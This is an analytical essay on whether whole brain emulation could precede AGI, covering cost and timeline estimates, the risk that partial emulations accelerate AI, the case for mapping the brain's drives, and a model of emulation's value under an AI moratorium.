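Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s.

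He calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take another ten years, and the human another 20 to 50. He extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his budget for the whole emulation assumes prices will keep falling.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. His late-2040s date is therefore not an estimate for copying a particular person with their memories and character. A safety plan that relies on copying someone trustworthy could not be carried out until later.

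Many forecasts put AGI much earlier. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. On 25 November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, November 2026). By this he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. If they are right, AGI could arrive before a complete emulation of a fly.

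Company leaders have an incentive to be optimistic about their own products, but recent experience gives their forecasts some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Most forecasters had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Even if AGI also took three times as long as Hassabis forecast, it would arrive by about 2035.

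Other methods give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends were in the 2030s. The most recent large survey of experts, from 2023, had a median of 2047, close to Schons's date for a human emulation. But that survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task, a higher standard than AGI, and its median was 13 years earlier than that of a survey the year before. For emulation to come first, AGI would have to arrive around 2047 or later, and the emulation project would have to meet an optimistic schedule.

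Emulation-first forecasts looked more reasonable a decade ago. Before publishing *The Age of Em*, Hanson asked AI researchers how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which implied that AGI was two to four centuries away, and he expected emulations within about a century. AI has since progressed far faster than those answers implied. A median date of 2064 for emulation is attributed to Sandberg, though accounts of its origin differ. That date is later than all the central AGI estimates above.

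### Faster routes

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed the most ambitious plan to beat this schedule. *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* outlines his ten-year plan, which is based on expansion microscopy and fluorescent labels. AI would use images of dead tissue to estimate how the neurons behave, and experiments on slices of human brain would test those estimates. He thought the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

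His case for feasibility starts from how quickly people react, which leaves too little time for chemicals to diffuse far through the brain. Fast signals between neurons must therefore be electrical, except where they cross the tiny gaps at synapses. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences across cell membranes, so a scan would need to capture membranes, synapses and the proteins in them, but could ignore most other material.

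In the 2023 dialogue, Dalrymple estimated the cost of such a scan. A human central nervous system occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and expanding it elevenfold in each direction would increase this to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, scans 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. Sandberg pointed out that mass production would reduce the price. If each doubling of output cut the unit cost by 20 per cent, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first.

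X-rays from a particle accelerator might be much faster. Dalrymple estimated that 300 X-ray stations costing $3 billion could finish the imaging in ten years if imaging became ten times faster. However, X-rays cannot distinguish many different protein labels, so this method works only if a neuron's shape and the size of its synapses reveal which proteins it contains. Testing that assumption would require the protein labelling that the X-ray method is meant to avoid. Dalrymple estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that membrane proteins would be an obstacle.

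Sandberg worried more about finding out what a simulation was missing. When a simulation behaves differently from a living brain, the cause might be the software, the scan, the experiment or an unknown biological process. With so many adjustable values, a team might keep tuning a bad model until it fitted the data. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, thought that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, might affect learning and signalling. She also doubted that success with a small piece of tissue would carry over to a whole brain, where distant regions influence one another.

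Several commenters objected that the argument from reaction times covers only what the brain does in a second or two, while much useful thought takes minutes or days and may depend on slower chemical changes. Dalrymple largely agreed, and replied that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still help if people could divide hard problems into short, independent pieces, but he was unsure whether this was possible. He was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted that even uploads that could learn would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

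Lo-fi uploading avoids the full scan, so it could arrive sooner. The organiser of the dialogue suggested training a large AI model to predict brain activity the way language models predict text. Thiergart thought existing models might be large enough, but there was too little high-quality data. She and Dalrymple also doubted that such a model would stay brain-like on unfamiliar inputs.

Training a model on video or writing would avoid the shortage of brain recordings. But if the model learned the full range of human abilities that way, it would itself be a form of AGI. Its developers would have changed what they trained the AGI to imitate, but emulation would not have arrived before AGI.

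### How far AI could help

AI has already sped up the tracing of neurons. Dalrymple expected it to help next with modelling the brain's dynamics, then with controlling microscopes more efficiently and designing better ones. He expected it to help last with planning the microscopes' manufacture and managing their repair, because automating those tasks would take something close to superintelligence. Sandberg expected AI assistants to make it much quicker to check a failed simulation for errors, but not necessarily to identify a missing biological process. The tasks that most need help therefore seem to require AI near or beyond the level of AGI, which emulation is supposed to precede.

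One rough schedule, which assumes superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, allows three to 12 months to find the update rules, two to four months to scan and test a mouse, and another two to four months to scan a human. These stages mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total is seven to 20 months. Newly grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, and preparing a brain chemically takes several weeks however many machines are available.

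Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process that much. Emulation requires many steps, and a failure at any of them can delay the rest. Much of the work involves handling fragile tissue, a skill that takes years of practice, and many procedures can go only as fast as the chemical reactions they depend on. Researchers may also find that they need to label hundreds of molecules instead of a few.

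The physical delays in the schedule last weeks or months, so they don't by themselves explain why emulation would take decades. Most of that time comes from shortages of money, skilled people and knowledge, some of which advanced AI could relieve. But the schedule allows for only a few failed attempts. If a scan misses an essential molecule, the team must start again with another brain, because scanning destroyed the first. Errors in the slow update rules might appear only after months of simulated life.

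Even the fastest version of this schedule begins after AGI has arrived. Emulation could still precede much more powerful AI if governments halted AI development for a year or more. In that case, work done now might bring the first emulation forward by a few weeks.

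## Whether funding emulation research now reduces risk

Bostrom worried that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AGI first, because both draw on the same neuroscience. He thought neuromorphic AGI would be the least safe kind. By this argument, someone who thinks an emulation would be safer than an AI designed from scratch might still do better to promote the designed AI.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains the ranking with a J-shaped curve. As an AI's design moves closer to the human brain, it becomes messier, and developers find it harder to give the AI the values they choose. Neuromorphic AI falls at the bottom of the curve. Safety rises again only when the likeness is very close, because a faithful copy already has compassion and other human values.

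Eth would still prefer emulation to come first, but supports speeding up only work that makes this more likely without also making neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. Eth suggests nanoscale neural probes, which could record from inside a living brain at a finer scale than a single cell. Eth thinks emulation depends on such detail, while neuromorphic AI depends more on a conceptual understanding of how the brain works.

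The probes may not meet the condition. Eth also expects them to reveal the structure and function of neural circuits, which neuromorphic designers want to know. A designer could use the first partial recordings, whereas an emulation team would need nearly all of them.

### Understanding before copying

Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a team could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. If so, emulation might arrive without revealing much about how intelligence works. Randal Koene of Carboncopies used to stress the same point, but has since called that view "a bit naïve". A team has to check that it collected the right data and chose the right model. To test a model of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, it must know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks the team doesn't need to understand what makes one person's brain different from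 another's.

Copying a brain might require understanding how it works. A computer can run a program that factors large numbers even if nobody knows how the program works, because engineers know exactly how the processor carries out each instruction. Nobody understands neurons that well, so a modeller has to decide which of a cell's many processes matter, which is hard without some idea of what the circuit is computing.

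If researchers learn how the brain works before they can emulate one, somebody could use that knowledge to build AGI first. AI developers could fill any gap in their knowledge with an artificial component, while an emulation team that did so would make its copy less faithful to the person. The race might be close if a complete human connectome were already stored by then. Even so, the emulation could take years longer if memories depended on something the connectome had missed, such as which genes are active in each neuron.

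### The case that partial success does harm

The critic who thinks a true emulation would be worth its risks still expects research towards one to do harm by default, because any route to a whole emulation would produce partial brain emulations first. The critic uses this term for a working copy of anything that makes human brains powerful, and for the tools and knowledge needed to make one. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.

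Progress is likely to be piecemeal because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Researchers would avoid partial results only if they had something like a scanner that produced no data for 95 per cent of its development and then all of it at once. The worm and fly models fit the critic's expectation of piecemeal progress, since they contain wiring and fast signals but no learning.

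The critic next argues that AI developers would use these partial results. A team that had emulated a mouse might stop there for safety, but another group could enlarge the mouse's cortex in software and train it as an AI. The critic concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has managed to copy.

One objection is that AI companies are advancing quickly without any help from brain research. The critic replies that the emulation plan assumes brains can do something important that current AI cannot, because otherwise an emulation would have no advantage over it. Once a team has put that ability into a computer, others can take it. This reply works against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but it is weaker against those who want them mainly for their values, since a project might in principle add human motives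 to abilities that AI already has.

At least one well-funded company is looking for useful ideas in the brain. Flourish, a start-up that develops brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relied on a report in Wired. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported in April that Thomas Reardon, who led work on Meta's Neural Band, was seeking funds at that valuation.

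Flourish's stated aim is to cut AI's power consumption, and one of its neuroscientists has reportedly spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". This supports the claim that developers would use partial emulations if they could get them. It also suggests that small grants change little, because Flourish's $500 million is more than 160 times the annual budget of Foresight's whole programme. The critic answers that a few determined people trying something most others think impossible might still find what a larger company misses.

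In principle, a single large project could prevent the harm by working in secret and releasing nothing until it had a complete emulation. The critic doubts that such a large and long project could avoid leaks. Staff move to other employers, and outsiders learn a good deal from hearing that something is possible. Copying the brain without understanding it would not prevent the harm either, because any tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.

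The last premise is that complete success is unlikely. The critic thinks solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be bad, and that a programme which makes progress will most likely stop in that range.

A programme that produces useful partial emulations does harm H whether or not it goes on to produce a full one. If it has probability p of producing a full emulation, with benefit B, it is worth funding only if pB > H. For example, if a full emulation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and the partial results would raise it by one, the programme would need more than a 10 per cent chance of finishing. The critic gives no figures for these quantities, and so shows how funding could backfire but not how likely that is.

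The critic isn't a neuroscientist, describes these opinions as recent, and allows several exceptions:

- Emulation might prove fairly easy, or reachable in one jump.
- A model of the brain's electrical activity alone might be useful despite being unable to learn.
- AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than expected.
- Flourish or another group might already have found the dangerous algorithms without yet turning them into a dangerous AI, leaving an emulation project with little to give away.
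- Some kinds of research, especially connectomics, might do more good than harm.

### Mapping the brain's drives

An AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain has made a fuller case for connectomics. They agree that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably produce dangerous AI methods first, but think mapping whole brains is worth funding for a different reason.

In the researcher's theory, the cortex and a few other brain regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the innate drives that steer the learning, such as hunger and the social instincts behind compassion. Developers need a learning algorithm to build AGI but few details of human drives, though they may badly need those details to make the AGI kind. If scientists work out the cortex first, developers could have an algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how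 to make it care about people.

The drives are hard to study because they depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own function. Specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so at the present rate the work would take centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not by itself identify the circuits for compassion.

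A whole-brain map should reveal much less about the cortex. A connectome records what one brain has learned, like the trained parameters of a neural network, and gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule the brain used. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in detail. The researcher expects a whole-brain map to add little that AI developers could use.

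The critic is unconvinced. AI safety researchers have often accepted a small speed-up in AI in the hope of a large gain in safety, and the critic thinks the results have been bad, partly because funders could not tell which trades were worth making. The critic also doubts that research that avoids the core of intelligence can explain what values are. The researcher replies that past failures justify scrutiny but not a blanket refusal, because almost any published work on alignment carries some risk of speeding up AI.

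Much of this disagreement comes from how the critic and the researcher rank delay against preparation. The critic mainly wants to postpone AGI, and so considers any leak a serious harm. The researcher expects AGI to arrive eventually whatever anyone does, and will accept it arriving slightly sooner in exchange for knowledge that might make it safer.

Timing may be the bigger weakness in the case for connectomics. The researcher now hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short. Interpreting it would take longer, so the work could easily finish after AGI arrives. A mouse connectome could come sooner, but it might not explain human social drives, which the researcher suspects differ even from those of chimpanzees.

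If the researcher is right about the cortex, imaging projects such as Collins's look safer than work on update rules, the part of the brain from which AI developers would learn most about learning. But an emulation needs those rules to do any lasting research, so a funder that avoided them would give up most of the benefit of emulation while lowering the risk of helping AI.

### How much sooner AGI would arrive

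The April 2026 estimate that put the cost of running an emulation at $40,000 an hour also includes a figure for this harm. By that estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make AGI arrive about a day earlier.

Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of the $1–2 billion that the world spends each year on neuroscience relevant to computation. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.21 per cent of a year's AI progress, or 0.8 days. Lower and higher inputs give a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

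The 3 per cent figure is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It had a weak connection to five and none to the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The high case uses 10 per cent to allow for a one-in-five chance each decade that deep learning stalls and neuroscience supplies a missing idea, bringing AGI forward by five years.

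These figures are based on the assumption that emulation research is like ordinary neuroscience. The critic would object that it is unusually dangerous because it targets the mechanisms that make brains intelligent, and that past influence is a poor guide to results nobody has yet achieved. The two views can be reconciled, because a $100 million grant probably wouldn't get far enough to produce a powerful partial emulation, while a programme large enough to complete a whole brain emulation might. Even if the harm grew only in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks.

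### What the money would buy

The April estimate gives little weight to the chance that emulation arrives before AGI, and it assumes that AI would soon outclass emulations if AI development continued. Early funding would therefore help mainly if governments imposed a moratorium on AI development after AGI arrived, and researchers used the AI they already had to build emulations before the moratorium ended.

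The schedule for emulation after AGI allows roughly 12 months for building it. By a rough guess, all the emulation work done before AGI would shorten this by half a month if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is 20 years away. A $100 million grant would be about half of all spending on this work in the first case but only 3 per cent in the second, because other funders would have spent far more by then. The grant itself would save about 0.3 months, or nine days, if AGI is five to ten years away.

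Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Let h be the chance per month that it collapses, T the time needed to build an emulation, and Δ the time saved. The moratorium survives for T months with probability e^(−hT), and the chance that it fails within a short period Δ is about hΔ. The value of arriving earlier is therefore

V ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT).

V is small when h is very small, because the moratorium lasts long enough anyway, and when h is large, because the moratorium collapses long before the emulation is ready. V is greatest at h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent.

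| Average length of moratorium | Chance it lasts 12 months | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The estimate uses 0.3 per cent because nobody can arrange for the moratorium to have the ideal length. It then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance that governments would agree to a moratorium, which gives a 1 per cent chance that both are true. In that case, having emulations in time is assumed to lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a figure described as generous.

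Multiplying 0.3 per cent by 1 per cent and then by 10 percentage points gives 0.0003 percentage points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so $100 million buys 0.03 basis points, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

The two 10 per cent guesses affect this result the most. Raising both to 50 per cent would give 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. The time saved, which is also a guess, matters a great deal too. A different collapse rate could at most triple the result.

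The size of the grant also matters a lot, because the field is too small to absorb much money quickly. The estimate assumes that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, which raises the rate to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. At $1 billion, the rate drops to 0.05. On these figures, a programme of Foresight's size might be defensible, but a crash programme would not be.

The acceleration of AGI is negligible according to the estimate, but the benefit of emulation work is so small that even a day's acceleration matters. Spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI 0.8 days closer. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk from AGI by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing those 0.8 days would add more risk than the emulation work removes. Most people who fear AGI enough to fund emulation probably think an extra year would lower the risk by more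 than that. For a $10 million grant, the threshold is about 0.7 percentage points, which is a closer call. Neither figure includes the value of what connectomics might reveal about human drives.

### The slowdowns on offer

Proposals to slow AI became more prominent in 2026, but none of the main ones would clearly delay it by 12 months. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

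Four to six of these waits would add up to a year, but unlike a year's moratorium, they would leave developers with a stronger model after each one. Emulations that arrived at the end would have to compete with AI several generations more advanced than at the start. Amodei's plan would also let the government block risky training, and a block could last longer than 90 days if officials kept renewing it.

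In the April model, finishing an emulation nine days sooner is worth as much as extending the moratorium by nine days. A funder with $100 million could therefore ask whether spending it on diplomacy or on methods of verifying that countries comply would extend a moratorium by more than nine days. Extra days of moratorium would also help every other kind of safety research, without requiring anyone to learn how the brain's algorithms work.
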